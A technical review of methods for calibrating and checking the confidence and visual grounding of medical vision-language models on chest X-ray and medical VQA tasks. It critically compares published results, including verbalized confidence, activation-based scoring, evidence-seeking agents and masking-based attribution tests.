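The easiest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask for one, but on medical image questions the score is usually too high. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) asked two small VLMs for a short rationale, an answer from four options and a confidence from 1 to 10. On OmniMedVQA, a large collection of medical image questions, Qwen2-VL answered 58.7% correctly. Its average confidence was 0.98 when it was right and 0.95 when it was wrong.

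They then trained the models to state their confidence more accurately, using four versions of each question. The image was either the original or plain black, and the answer options were either the original set or a shuffled set with new wrong answers. The model answered each version ten times, and the share of correct answers became the target for its confidence. Another training term made the confidence change between versions by as much as the accuracy did. If a model is right eight times out of ten with the original image and three times with the black one, its confidence should fall by 0.5.

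Such training is necessary because, without it, both models invented findings on the black image. MedGemma's output described a mass at the root of the lung and diagnosed kidney cancer, while Qwen2-VL's described a hand with "prominent swelling and tenderness". Tenderness is something a patient feels, so no image could have shown it. The models also got some black-image questions right, through general knowledge or by eliminating options. The correct confidence without an image is therefore not always zero, which is a good reason to measure it for each question.

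The table gives the results for MedGemma, which was trained on 4,000 OmniMedVQA questions but not on the other two question sets. SteerConf is an existing method that asks the model each question several times, with instructions to be more or less cautious, and combines the answers.

| Questions | Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | Untrained | 0.146 | 0.219 | 0.628 | 70.5% |
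| OmniMedVQA | SteerConf | 0.050 | 0.196 | 0.693 | 69.6% |
| OmniMedVQA | Trained | 0.184 | 0.111 | 0.926 | 80.5% |
| PMC-VQA | Untrained | 0.445 | 0.445 | 0.533 | 45.5% |
| PMC-VQA | SteerConf | 0.302 | 0.336 | 0.615 | 46.2% |
| PMC-VQA | Trained | 0.097 | 0.243 | 0.640 | 46.3% |
| MedXpertQA | Untrained | 0.656 | 0.617 | 0.486 | 23.8% |
| MedXpertQA | SteerConf | 0.487 | 0.448 | 0.501 | 23.8% |
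| MedXpertQA | Trained | 0.184 | 0.257 | 0.514 | 23.4% |

On OmniMedVQA, SteerConf had by far the lowest ECE, but mostly because its scores clustered near the model's overall accuracy. They averaged 0.71 for correct answers and 0.58 for wrong ones. The trained model's scores averaged 0.72 and 0.32, a wider gap that is much more useful to someone deciding which answers to check. Its ECE was higher mainly because its scores were too low, and rescaling them could probably correct that without changing their order.

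The gains on the new question sets were much smaller than the ECE column suggests. The trained model gets 46.3% of PMC-VQA right, and assigning a confidence of 0.463 to every answer would give a Brier score of 0.249, barely worse than the model's 0.243. On MedXpertQA, the same approach would give 0.179, much better than the model's 0.257. Training had made the model less confident overall on MedXpertQA, but its AUROC of 0.514 means that its confidence scores still didn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Senoglu and colleagues acknowledge this and found the same with every method they tried on those questions.

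On OmniMedVQA, removing the term that links confidence to the change in accuracy lowered AUROC from 0.926 to 0.736 but slightly improved ECE, to 0.166. A developer who tuned the system on ECE alone would have removed this term, even though it was the most valuable part.

### Scoring what the model saw apart from its reasoning

A wrong answer about an effusion can come from misreading the film or from drawing the wrong conclusion from a correct reading. A single confidence doesn't show which is more likely. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained models to describe the image, state a confidence in that description, reason from it, and state a second confidence in the reasoning. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the two:

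overall = 2 × visual × reasoning ÷ (visual + reasoning)

Xiao and colleagues combine visual confidence and reasoning confidence using the harmonic mean because it stays closer to the lower score. Scores of 0.3 and 0.9 give 0.45, compared with 0.6 for an ordinary average. Even 0.45 is too high if the answer is right only when both steps are right. If errors in the two steps were independent, the probability that both are right would be 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Training partly compensates for this by rewarding the model when the overall score matches whether the answer was correct.

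The harder problem is that nobody has labelled whether each image description is right. Xiao and colleagues substitute a measure that is high when two things are true: hiding 80% of the image changes the model's word probabilities a lot, which suggests that the description depends on the image, and the model has little uncertainty about which words to choose. Training then pushes the model's stated visual confidence towards this measure. On 1,500 descriptions judged by Gemini 3 Pro, the measure separated correct from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.746. That is decent, but the measure is still far from a true label, and a model that consistently mistakes a skin fold for the edge of a lung would presumably score well on it.

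Xiao and colleagues tested the method on 13 general benchmarks, mostly mathematics and logic problems with pictures. The average ECE of a 4-billion-parameter model fell from 0.421 to 0.098. Accuracy also rose from 51.6% to 72.7%, which by itself improves the calibration of an overconfident model. A fairer comparison is with RLCR, a similar method that trains a single confidence score. It reached 70.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.167.

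Splitting the score into two confidences made little difference when the model was rewarded only for the overall one. Its ECE was 0.164, almost the same as RLCR's. The improvement came after Xiao and colleagues added the substitute measure of visual certainty, which lowered ECE to 0.121, and then penalised poorly grounded words more heavily when the answer was wrong.

Removing the images from a set of mathematics problems lowered the untrained model's average confidence only from 0.93 to 0.70. It lowered RLCR's from 0.94 to 0.53 and VL-Calibration's from 0.83 to 0.22.

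A missing image is easy to notice, though, and a validator is more likely to face a normal-looking film that doesn't show what the claim says. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested that situation with several methods, including VL-Calibration, retrained on SLAKE, the collection of medical scans and questions. The researchers swapped each image for a real one with a different correct answer to the same question, then kept the cases in which the model went from right to wrong. They measured the share of those cases in which confidence was higher for the original image, counting ties as half, so 0.5 means that confidence didn't respond to the swap in either direction.

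VL-Calibration scored 0.55 with one small model and 0.61 with another, so it responded only slightly to the wrong image, although it had responded strongly to a missing one in the original study. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and questions. Accuracy on SLAKE was also lower with VL-Calibration than with training on answers alone, by about 5 points with one model and 9 with the other.

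### Reading confidence from inside the model

Xie and colleagues propose a different approach, DualRead, which doesn't ask the model for a confidence at all. They first train the model only to answer correctly, then freeze it. Small separate networks read its internal activations just before it starts to answer and again after it has finished, and each reading gives a probability that the answer is right. The second reading also compares the answer with the model's internal representation of the image. DualRead then averages the two in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds:

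log-odds of the final score = ½ × log-odds before + ½ × log-odds after

For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 combine to 0.79. Good's method would add the weights of evidence instead of averaging them, but both readings come from the same model and the same image, so adding would count much of the evidence twice.

On 1,061 SLAKE questions, DualRead's AUROC was about 0.95 with both models, while the confidences the models stated in digits had AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.51. In one run that Xie and colleagues examined, one model stated 100% confidence in 1,060 of the 1,061 answers and the other in all of them, although only about two-thirds of the answers were correct. The models' activations evidently held information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their stated confidences reflected almost none of it. DualRead also did better in the image-swap test, scoring 0.78 and 0.82.

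The advantage shrank on six other medical question sets. DualRead's average AUROC fell to about 0.67 with the first model and 0.65 with the second, and SAPLMA, a simpler method that uses the activations at only one point, did slightly better. DualRead's average Brier score with the first model was 0.267, worse than the 0.25 that always predicting 0.5 would give. A hospital that used such a score would need to recalibrate it on its own films. It would also need access to the model's activations, which rules out models offered only as an online service, such as the GPT-4o director in CXRAgent.

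### An agent that decides when to look for evidence

The systems described so far attach a confidence to a finished answer. *Learning to Seek Evidence* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one that built TUNE) describes an agent that updates its confidence as it works. The agent, a 3-billion-parameter VLM, keeps a "Hypothesis Box" with the current probability of a finding and a record of every step so far. The starting probability comes from either how common the finding is in the dataset or the VLM's initial estimate.

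At each step the agent chooses one of four actions:

- **Probe & Ground** calls a separate image tool, which returns a score for the finding and sometimes a region. The agent updates its probability and continues.
- **Claim** pushes the current probability further from 0.5 and ends the process.
- **Abstain** sets the probability to 0.5 and ends the process.
- **Stop** ends the process with the probability unchanged.

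If the agent finishes without probing, the probability returns to its starting value. This is sensible because it prevents the agent from becoming more confident by reasoning alone. In the main experiments, the agent could take at most three steps.

The image tool has two modes. It first tries a classifier that scores the whole image and returns no region. If that classifier can't handle the finding, the tool computes a heatmap from another classifier, proposes a region around the peak, and bases the score on how strong the peak is. The tool then calibrates the raw score:

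evidence = σ(raw score ÷ T + b)

Here σ converts log-odds to a probability, and T and b are numbers learned separately for each finding. Without calibration, a raw score of 2 would give a probability of 0.88. If the tool had been overconfident about effusions, T might be 2 and b −0.5, which would lower the probability to 0.62.

The agent combines this with its current probability by taking a weighted average:

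new probability = (1 − α) × current probability + α × evidence

The weight α is between 0 and 1, so the result can never exceed the larger of the two numbers. In the effusion case, one report with a ratio of 8 gave a probability of 0.67. A second, independent report of the same strength should raise that to 0.94, but any weighted average of 0.67 and 0.67 is 0.67. Averaging therefore leaves out the effect of corroboration, which is a safe mistake when the two tools share an encoder but a harmful one when they really are independent.

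Averaging can also count the same evidence more than once. Suppose α is 0.5, the agent starts with a probability of 0.20, and the tool returns 0.80. The probability becomes 0.50. If the agent probes the same film again and gets 0.80 again, the probability rises to 0.65.

The ceiling applies only to the averaging step. Claim can raise the probability above it by multiplying the log-odds by a constant γ greater than 1. With γ = 2, a probability of 0.67 becomes 0.80 without new evidence. Training may teach the agent to use Claim only when the evidence is good, but the increase itself is not based on the image.

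Huang and colleagues trained the agent with reinforcement learning, using the negative squared error of its final probability as the reward. To save computing time, they had the VLM produce a score during training instead of running the image tool. The agent therefore used these substitute scores to learn when to consult the tool.

### How much the evidence helped

In the main test, Huang and colleagues compared several versions of the agent on 200 VinDr-CXR cases covering pneumothorax, cardiomegaly, pleural effusion and consolidation. "Image tool" in the table refers to the tool described above. The other source of evidence is a calibrated score from an external model, which the paper calls "reliable but non-visual".

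| Version | Source of evidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that cannot probe | none | 0.491 |
| Second baseline | none | 0.401 |
| Agent before training | non-visual score | 0.442 |
| Agent after training | non-visual score | 0.403 |
| Agent before training | image tool | 0.483 |
| Agent after training | image tool | 0.499 |
| Constant forecast of 0.5 | none | 0.250 |

The headline result is an 18% improvement in Brier score, from 0.491 to 0.403. But the second baseline, which never looks for evidence, scored 0.401, slightly better than the trained agent. A constant forecast of 0.5 would have scored 0.250, much better than every version. The agent could have produced that forecast itself by probing once and then abstaining on every case.

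The agent that cannot probe had an ECE of 0.491, the same as its Brier score. Both equal the error rate when a model outputs only 0 or 1, so this agent was probably giving near-certain forecasts and getting almost half of them wrong. Moving such forecasts towards 0.5 will improve the Brier score, even if the change uses no information about the patient. The trained agent used evidence on 38.5% of cases. Replacing a random 38.5% of the original forecasts with 0.5 would give an expected Brier score of 0.615 × 0.491 + 0.385 × 0.25 = 0.398, about the same improvement as the trained agent's.

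The improvement also depended on the non-visual score. When the trained agent used the image tool, its Brier score was 0.499, worse than with no evidence. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the image tool's poorly calibrated scores and conclude that the quality of evidence matters more than the amount. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means the experiment doesn't support the paper's central idea that looking for visual evidence makes the agent's diagnoses more reliable.

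Allowing the agent more steps made little difference to its Brier score, which stayed between 0.383 and 0.400 on a larger set of 348 cases as the limit rose from one step to four. With a limit of four, the agent took 1.3 steps on average. On 600 cases from CheXpert, the untrained agent had a Brier score of 0.271, and recalibrating it for the new dataset lowered the score to 0.265.

### The masking test

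Huang and colleagues also tested whether the agent's evidence affected its answer. For the 77 cases in which the trained agent had used evidence, they masked the region it had used and ran the agent again. The Brier score rose from 0.441 to 0.470. They conclude that the region was "causally integral" to the decision.

They say this test used the configuration that takes its evidence from the non-visual score, but they also say the evidence in these 77 cases came from the image tool. Under the paper's definitions, these can't both be true. If the evidence was non-visual, it had no image region to mask, so the change must have come from the VLM's own view of the film or from something else. If the evidence came from the image tool, the test wasn't run on the version that produced the main result.

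The test also lacks a comparison with masks of the same size placed elsewhere. Any black patch makes a film look unusual, so a patch anywhere might produce some of the 0.029. A related test of the image tool did include random masks. Covering the regions radiologists had marked lowered the tool's score by 0.133, and random masks lowered it by 0.084, so well over half of the drop had nothing to do with the finding.

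Covering the region that the tool had chosen didn't change its score. Huang and colleagues explain that the tool moves to the next-highest peak. This is plausible and would be a problem for testing any tool that searches again. But the random masks in that comparison had no effect either, which the explanation doesn't account for.

The part of this work worth keeping is its record of steps. A radiologist can see the probability before each probe, what the tool returned and how far the probability moved, which is the information needed to notice when the same evidence has counted twice.

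### Setting thresholds from the costs of errors

An agent with a calibrated probability can report the claim, dismiss it, or defer to a radiologist. The best choice depends on what each mistake costs. Reporting a claim with probability p has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false report, and dismissing it has an expected cost of p × the cost of a missed finding. Deferring costs some of the radiologist's time. If the radiologist's own errors are small enough to ignore, the agent should:

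- report the claim if p is at least 1 − (cost of review ÷ cost of a false report)
- dismiss it if p is at most (cost of review ÷ cost of a missed finding)
- defer in between.

Suppose the loss is 1 for a radiologist's review, 5 for a falsely reported effusion and 20 for a missed one. The agent should report an effusion if its probability is at least 0.80, dismiss it if the probability is at most 0.05, and otherwise defer to a radiologist. In the running case the probability is 0.375, so the agent should defer. Double-counting evidence could change the decision. For two agreeing models that share an encoder, naive multiplication gave 0.94, which is high enough to report, but the correct probability is 0.76, so the agent should defer.

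The two thresholds are far from symmetrical because, in this example, missing an effusion is worse than falsely reporting one. For a small effusion that needs no treatment, a false report could easily be the worse error. Clinicians have to decide how much weight to give each error, and they should do so for each finding.

This assumes that judgments scored 0.80 are right 80% of the time. The models that almost always stated 100% confidence would rarely defer at any threshold. Changing the threshold can't fix such a score, because it affects how many claims the model defers but not how well the score separates true claims from false ones.

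Senoglu and colleagues found that better confidence scores helped catch more errors. They sent answers scoring below 3 on the 1-to-10 scale for human review. On OmniMedVQA, 10.6% of the trained MedGemma's answers went to review, and 91.5% of those were wrong, which caught about half of all its errors. With SteerConf, 4.6% of answers went to review, which caught 9.9% of the errors. With the untrained model, 0.1% went to review, which caught essentially none.

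They also tried a threshold of 6, above which the model could offer a recommendation. Out of 100 MedXpertQA questions, the untrained MedGemma made 76 wrong recommendations and the trained one made 25. The trained model made fewer mainly because it recommended less often. Its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones on those questions, so most of the recommendations it still made were probably also wrong.

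### Risk and coverage

A department may not be able to judge how bad each mistake would be, but it usually knows how many claims its radiologists have time to review, so the order of the scores matters more than their exact values. A risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate among accepted claims (the risk) changes with the share of claims accepted (the coverage), as the agent accepts claims from most to least confident. In the earlier example with 100 claims, accepting only the 60 claims scored 0.9 gives a coverage of 60% and a risk of 25%. Accepting all of them gives a risk of 45%.

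The area under this curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Xie and colleagues compared DualRead with a common method that asks the model the same question eight times and measures how often the answers agree. On SLAKE, with the smaller of their two models, the area was 0.094 for DualRead and 0.179 for repeated questioning. On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions that neither method had trained on, it was 0.387 for DualRead and 0.379 for repeated questioning. Repeated questioning is much slower, but it doesn't require access to the model's activations and did just as well on the unfamiliar questions.

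An average over the whole curve can hide confident errors, which matter most. Xie and colleagues therefore also counted wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.9, all of which an agent would accept if it used 0.9 as its threshold. On SLAKE's closed questions, such as those with a yes-or-no answer, these errors made up 18.2% of all answers with RLCR and 1.0% with DualRead. On VQA-RAD's open questions, they made up 7.1% with DualRead.

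Conformal methods can set a threshold with a guarantee. Suppose a hospital wants at most 5% of false claims to get past the validator. It collects 99 false claims from its own films, scores them, and sets the threshold at the 95th-lowest score. If the next false claim comes from the same kind of patients and films, it has at most a 5% chance of scoring above the threshold. This holds even if the scores are badly calibrated, but if they don't separate true claims from false ones well, the threshold will also block many true claims.

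The guarantee is an average over all films, so it could hold for the hospital as a whole even if the validator accepts far more of the false claims about supine patients. It also limits only the share of false claims that the validator accepts. If tools rarely make true claims of an uncommon finding, most of the accepted claims of that finding could still be false.

An agent that defers should send the radiologist the list of weights along with the probability. A probability of 0.375 can come from conflicting evidence, as in the running case, and a second look at the left lung base might then resolve the conflict. It can also come from an uninformative film of a patient whose risk was already 37.5%, and that patient needs another view or an ultrasound scan.

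## Testing whether the cited region drove the answer

Suppose a VLM answers "yes" to a question about a left pleural effusion and cites a blunted left costophrenic angle. A researcher can test whether the angle drove the answer by changing the angle, leaving the rest of the film alone and running the model again. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the angle probably contributed to the answer. If it stays at 0.90, either the model did not use the angle or the rest of the film was enough for the same answer.

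### Necessary and sufficient regions

A region is necessary for an answer if the model stops giving that answer when the region is removed. It is sufficient if the model still gives the answer when only that region is left. For a claim of an enlarged heart, the heart is necessary but not sufficient, because the answer also depends on the width of the chest. For a large effusion, the blunted angle may be sufficient but not necessary, because the fluid's curved upper edge is also visible.

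In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) ran both tests on chest X-ray classifiers, covering either the lungs or everything except the lungs. For all five conditions they studied, classifiers trained on whole films did better with the lungs covered than with only the lungs visible. With only the lungs visible, results for atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia were close to or below chance.

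They take this as a sign that the classifiers rely on shortcuts. The best evidence is that classifiers they trained and tested on films with a box around the lungs blacked out still had an AUROC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the X-ray view reached 0.60.

The poor results with only the lungs are harder to interpret. Pleural fluid lies outside the lung, so a lung outline may cut it off. A classifier trained on whole films also has no training on images of lungs alone against a black background. Classifiers trained on such cut-outs did well on them, so the lungs contained useful information, and some of the failure probably came from how unfamiliar the images were.

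### What to put in place of the region

Most image networks need a value for every pixel, so a researcher who removes a region has to replace it with something else. The replacement can affect the output independently of the removal.

| Replacement | Main advantage | Artefact on a chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Removes everything in the region | Air is black on an X-ray, so the patch can look like a pneumothorax |
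| Grey | Avoids the appearance of air | Over a lung, the patch can look like fluid or pneumonia |
| Blur | Leaves no hard edge | A large effusion is still a large white area |
| Inpainting, in which an image generator repaints the region | The film still looks normal | The generator may leave part of the finding, or change something else |

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) used everyday photographs to show how serious the problem can be. When they blacked out parts of a picture of a flatworm, a convolutional network (an older design that slides small filters across the image) labelled it a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, apparently in reaction to the pattern of black squares. Across many photographs, once a quarter of the image was black, most of the network's answers had little to do with what remained.

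This can ruin a test of explanations. Jain and colleagues covered the regions that one attribution method had ranked highest, and the network's answers changed about as quickly as when random regions were covered. The test therefore couldn't separate a real explanation from a random one. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches, largely avoid the problem because a researcher can delete a patch without replacing it. Training a convolutional network on images with missing patches also helps.

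The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that there is no agreed best way to erase part of an image, and suggests blurring or inpainting. It seems safest to run the test with two erasure methods and trust the result only if they agree.

### Two earlier tests of heatmaps

Some early tests of heatmaps left the image unchanged. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers. Some popular methods still drew nearly the same heatmap, so their heatmaps could not have been explaining what the network had learned. *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Saporta and colleagues, 2022) tested plausibility rather than faithfulness, by comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines. It found that every method located abnormalities less accurately than a radiologist did.

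### How MedGround-Bench selects its cases

Researchers can score an attribution method fairly only on cases where they know which region drove the model's answer. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) built MedGround-Bench to provide such cases. They took 6,170 findings marked with bounding boxes from Chest ImaGenome, VinDr-CXR and PadChest-GR, and turned each into a question of the form "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?"

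They put these questions to six open models: two sizes each of Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, and two versions of MedGemma. All are fairly small, with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every question twice, once directly and once after step-by-step reasoning. Xiong and colleagues kept a case only if it passed three filters:

1. The model answered correctly.
2. The answer changed when RadEdit, an X-ray inpainting model, repainted the boxed area to remove the finding.
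3. The answer stayed the same when RadEdit repainted the area outside the box.

This left 3,940 cases, 1,880 with direct answers and 2,060 with reasoning. Each case pairs one model with one question, so the same X-ray can appear several times.

The filters discarded about 95% of the original pairs. About 51% of the models' direct answers were wrong, and another 44% were correct but failed one of the editing tests. Only about one in ten correct answers passed both tests.

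Xiong and colleagues call the correct answers that failed "ungrounded", but the model may still have used the finding in some of them. RadEdit may not have removed the finding completely, in which case "yes" was still the right answer. The model may also have used evidence outside the box, such as the width of the chest when judging the heart. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the filters may exclude such cases.

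A model could also get every question right by always answering "yes", because every question is about a finding that is present. Such a model would fail the second filter every time. The smaller Gemma 3 came close to this on Chest ImaGenome. With reasoning, it answered 92% of the questions correctly, but under 5% passed all the filters.

Even so, the selection makes the benchmark a reasonable test of attribution methods. If a method can't find the region in cases where repainting it reversed the answer, there is little reason to trust it elsewhere. But the results apply only to correct "yes" answers that depended on one marked area, so they don't show how well any method finds the cause of a wrong answer or the evidence behind a correct "no".

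The filters also favour large findings. On Chest ImaGenome, questions about findings spanning more than two anatomical regions made up 27.8% of the original set but 44.7% of the cases kept, probably because repainting a larger area is more likely to change the answer. The two MedGemma models supplied over half of the direct cases, so the averages mostly reflect their results.

### How the existing methods scored

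Xiong and colleagues tested 11 existing attribution methods. Three use the model's attention weights, which control how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of the calculation. Four use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the image or in the model's internal values. Two prompt the model to name its evidence or draw a box around it, and two cover parts of the image and record the effect. The table gives percentages for six of these methods and for MedFocus, Xiong and colleagues' new method.

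| Method | IoU, Chest ImaGenome | IoU, PadChest-GR | IoU, VinDr-CXR | Precision, VinDr-CXR | Recall, VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 22.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 100.0 |
| GradCAM (gradients) | 34.5 | 20.3 | 8.5 | 12.0 | 68.9 |
| Occlusion (covering patches) | 22.2 | 20.6 | 13.6 | 22.1 | 43.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7 | 13.1 | 9.4 | 15.1 | 30.4 |
| Asking the model for a box | 8.2 | 7.6 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 12.2 |
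| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 33.0 | 14.9 | 16.0 | 79.9 |

On VinDr-CXR, gradient-weighted attention had a recall of 100% but an overlap (IoU) of only 8%. Marking the whole film would give the same scores if the finding took up 8% of it. The method's precision was also almost identical to its IoU on all three datasets, which suggests that it was marking nearly everything.

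Marking the whole film is a useful baseline because anyone can do it without knowing anything about the model. None of the other ten methods had a higher IoU than gradient-weighted attention on Chest ImaGenome or PadChest-GR. On VinDr-CXR, where the findings are smaller, occlusion had the highest IoU of those ten, at 13.6%.

Converting heatmaps to boxes kept only the hottest tenth of each map, which put some methods at a disadvantage. Xiong and colleagues therefore tuned this threshold separately for each of three methods on each model. Average IoU rose from 14.0% to 25.3% for the best single attention head, from 13.2% to 26.4% for integrated gradients and from 20.4% to 25.8% for occlusion. But gradient-weighted attention, which marks nearly the whole film, averages about 26% on the same cases, so the three methods were no better than that even after tuning.

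Asking the model for a bounding box worked very poorly. This matters for agents because a validator that asks a VLM where it saw an effusion will get coordinates, but these results suggest they are a poor guide to which part of the image the VLM used.

### How MedFocus works

MedFocus covers whole anatomical structures and measures which one matters most to the answer. It works in five steps:

1. It takes 11 named regions, including each lung, the heart and each costophrenic angle, from the most similar of 16 normal X-rays. It then uses a mathematical matching procedure to find the corresponding places on the patient's film.
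2. MedSAM refines the outline of each region.
3. MedFocus blacks out a box around each region in turn, and around four left-right pairs, such as both lungs.
4. For each blacked-out film, it calculates how much less likely the model's original answer has become.
5. It reports the region or pair with the largest effect. If no effect is large enough, it returns the whole image.

The effect of covering region c is a sum over the tokens (words or parts of words) in the original answer:

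Δ(c) = sum over tokens of max(0, log p(token with original film) − log p(token with region c covered))

MedFocus converts Δ(c) to a ratio, r(c) = exp(−Δ(c)). A region qualifies only if its ratio is below 0.75.

| Probability of "yes", original film | Probability with region covered | Δ | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.50 | Counts |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.94 | Too small to count |
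| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.00 | Treated as no effect |

When the answer's probability falls, the ratio is the new probability divided by the old one. The threshold of 0.75 therefore requires the probability to fall by more than a quarter.

### Evidence against the answer

In the last row of the table, covering the region made "yes" more likely. The difference in logarithms is log(0.60) − log(0.90) = −0.41, but the formula replaces negative values with zero. MedFocus therefore treats this region the same as one that had no effect on the answer.

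Covering a region that refutes the answer should make that answer more likely. For example, a sharp left costophrenic angle counts against an effusion, so hiding it should raise the probability of "yes". Xiong and colleagues discard such increases because they indicate contradictory rather than supporting evidence. That is sensible when the benchmark's boxes mark only findings that are present, but a validator that has to report both kinds of evidence needs the negative numbers these increases produce.

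Keeping the sign would also let a validator give the evidence a weight. In the example, hiding the angle raises the odds of "yes" from 0.60/0.40 = 1.5 to 0.90/0.10 = 9, so the visible angle had divided the model's odds by 6, a weight of −7.8 decibans. A radiologist could compare this with how much a sharp angle should count on that kind of film. The weight measures the model's use of the angle, not the true strength of the evidence, and it could partly reflect the black patch.

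Ignoring tokens that become more likely causes another problem in longer answers. Suppose covering a region makes 50 tokens in an explanation 1% less likely and another 50 tokens 1% more likely. The changes almost cancel, but MedFocus adds up only the decreases. The ratio is 0.99 to the power of 50, or 0.61, so the region counts as having driven the answer.

MedFocus fell back on the whole image much less often when models reasoned step by step. Xiong and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes models use anatomical evidence more consistently. But small decreases also have more chances to add up in a longer answer, which could lower the fallback rate even if models used the evidence no more consistently.

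### How much better MedFocus is

MedFocus had the highest IoU on all three datasets, beating the best existing method by 15.0 points on Chest ImaGenome, 10.3 on PadChest-GR and 1.2 on VinDr-CXR. The gain on Chest ImaGenome may be partly due to the dataset itself, because MedFocus selects from regions that Chest ImaGenome defines, and the dataset's boxes mark the same kind of region.

The small gain on VinDr-CXR shows the main weakness of MedFocus, which is that it can't mark anything smaller than its named regions. If a model relied on a small nodule, MedFocus would at best mark the lung around it. In practice, it usually chose the lungs. On the direct VinDr-CXR cases, its answer included the left lung 59% of the time and the left costophrenic angle less than 3% of the time.

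Blacking out regions worked better than inpainting them with RadEdit (average IoU of 37.9% vs. 32.3%). This is a little surprising, because Xiong and colleagues had used RadEdit to select the cases. To check whether the black patch itself was responsible, they covered the chosen region and then a box of the same size elsewhere. The average probability of the original answer was 0.22 with the chosen region covered and 0.57 with the other box.

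The gap is large, but the comparison somewhat favors MedFocus's region over the second box. MedFocus chose its region because covering it had the largest effect, so that region would tend to show the larger effect even if the effects were partly random. A stricter test would choose the region using one kind of mask and measure its effect with another.

### Comparing heatmaps with the effect of covering patches

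*Attention Without Grounding* examines some of the same questions without filtering the cases first. The researchers tested three versions of MedGemma, along with LLaVA-Rad, Qwen3-VL and CheXagent, a chest X-ray specialist. They used three tests:

- **Overlap with boxes.** Does the model's attention cover the radiologists' boxes better than it covers boxes that the researchers moved or placed at random?
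- **Share inside the outline.** How much of the heatmap falls within a radiologist's outline of the finding?
- **Effect of covering patches.** Does the heatmap highlight the patches that change the answer when a grey square covers them?

On 637 questions about PadChest films, the standard MedGemma's attention covered 3.7% of the radiologists' boxes, compared with 4.2% to 5.2% of the misplaced boxes. The CheXlocalize test had 643 samples across ten types of finding, and the same film could appear in several of them. No method for any VLM put more than 22% of its heat inside the outlines.

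For the patch test, the researchers divided each film into a 16 by 16 grid, covered the patches one at a time, and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer fell or rose. The main comparison used signed values, with negative values for patches that counted against the answer. The correlation between attention and these values was −0.10 for the standard MedGemma and −0.12 for Qwen3-VL, which used a coarser grid. Attention tended to be slightly weaker on patches that supported the answer more strongly.

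These correlations are too close to zero for the minus sign to mean much. On VinDr-CXR, MedGemma's correlation was +0.06. These results suggest that attention carries very little information about which patches affect the answer.

LLaVA-Rad's heatmap had a positive correlation of 0.14 with the effects of covering patches of the image, but those effects were close to zero. The model hardly used the image. It gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, and almost none of the effect of covering patches fell inside the radiologists' boxes.

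The answers were sometimes better grounded than the heatmaps suggested. For the standard MedGemma, 14.8% of the total effect of covering patches fell inside the radiologists' boxes, compared with 8.7% of its attention. For CheXagent, the researchers compared covering the whole box with covering a random area of the same size. Covering the box had a much larger effect on VinDr-CXR, with either grey or blur, but no clear effect on PadChest. A test on one dataset therefore may not show whether a model uses the right region on another.

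The heatmaps of the two chest X-ray classifiers used as controls matched the true outlines better than shuffled ones on every measure. But the best MedGemma heatmaps also did so on at least one measure for eight of ten findings, so this test separates the two groups less clearly than the paper's summary suggests.

The paper also describes the classifiers as passing all three tests, but it doesn't report how well either one's heatmaps correlate with the effects of covering patches. The closest result is from a related test that restores or removes pixels in the order the heatmap ranks them. One classifier scored 0.690 when pixels were restored in the heatmap's order and 0.666 when they were restored in random order, a small but statistically significant difference. The evidence that a good heatmap could pass the patch test is therefore indirect.

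### Editing what an explanation names

VLMs often explain their answers in words, and *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) proposes a way to test those explanations directly. A VLM answers a question about an image and explains its answer. A language model picks out the visual features that the explanation cites, and an image editor changes one of them. The VLM then answers the same question about the edited image, and another language model judges whether the new answer and explanation fit the change.

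*EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a VLM identified a racket by its strings. An image editor then replaced the strings with a solid, paddle-like surface. The VLM gave the same answer and still cited the strings, so its explanation did not describe the new image.

The benchmark has 300 image-question pairs, drawn from everyday photographs, driving scenes and tests of spatial reasoning. A response passes if the answer is consistent with the edited image and the explanation doesn't rely on anything the editor removed. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 60% of the time, and the other five models between 44% and 57%. The answers were usually more consistent than the explanations, so some models changed their answer correctly but still cited the missing feature.

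The automatic judge is fairly reliable. It and two human scorers all gave the same verdict on 83 of 100 edits. But the scores depend on which language model is the judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash's pass rate was 53% to 54% with GPT-5.2 as the judge and 60% to 61% with Qwen3.

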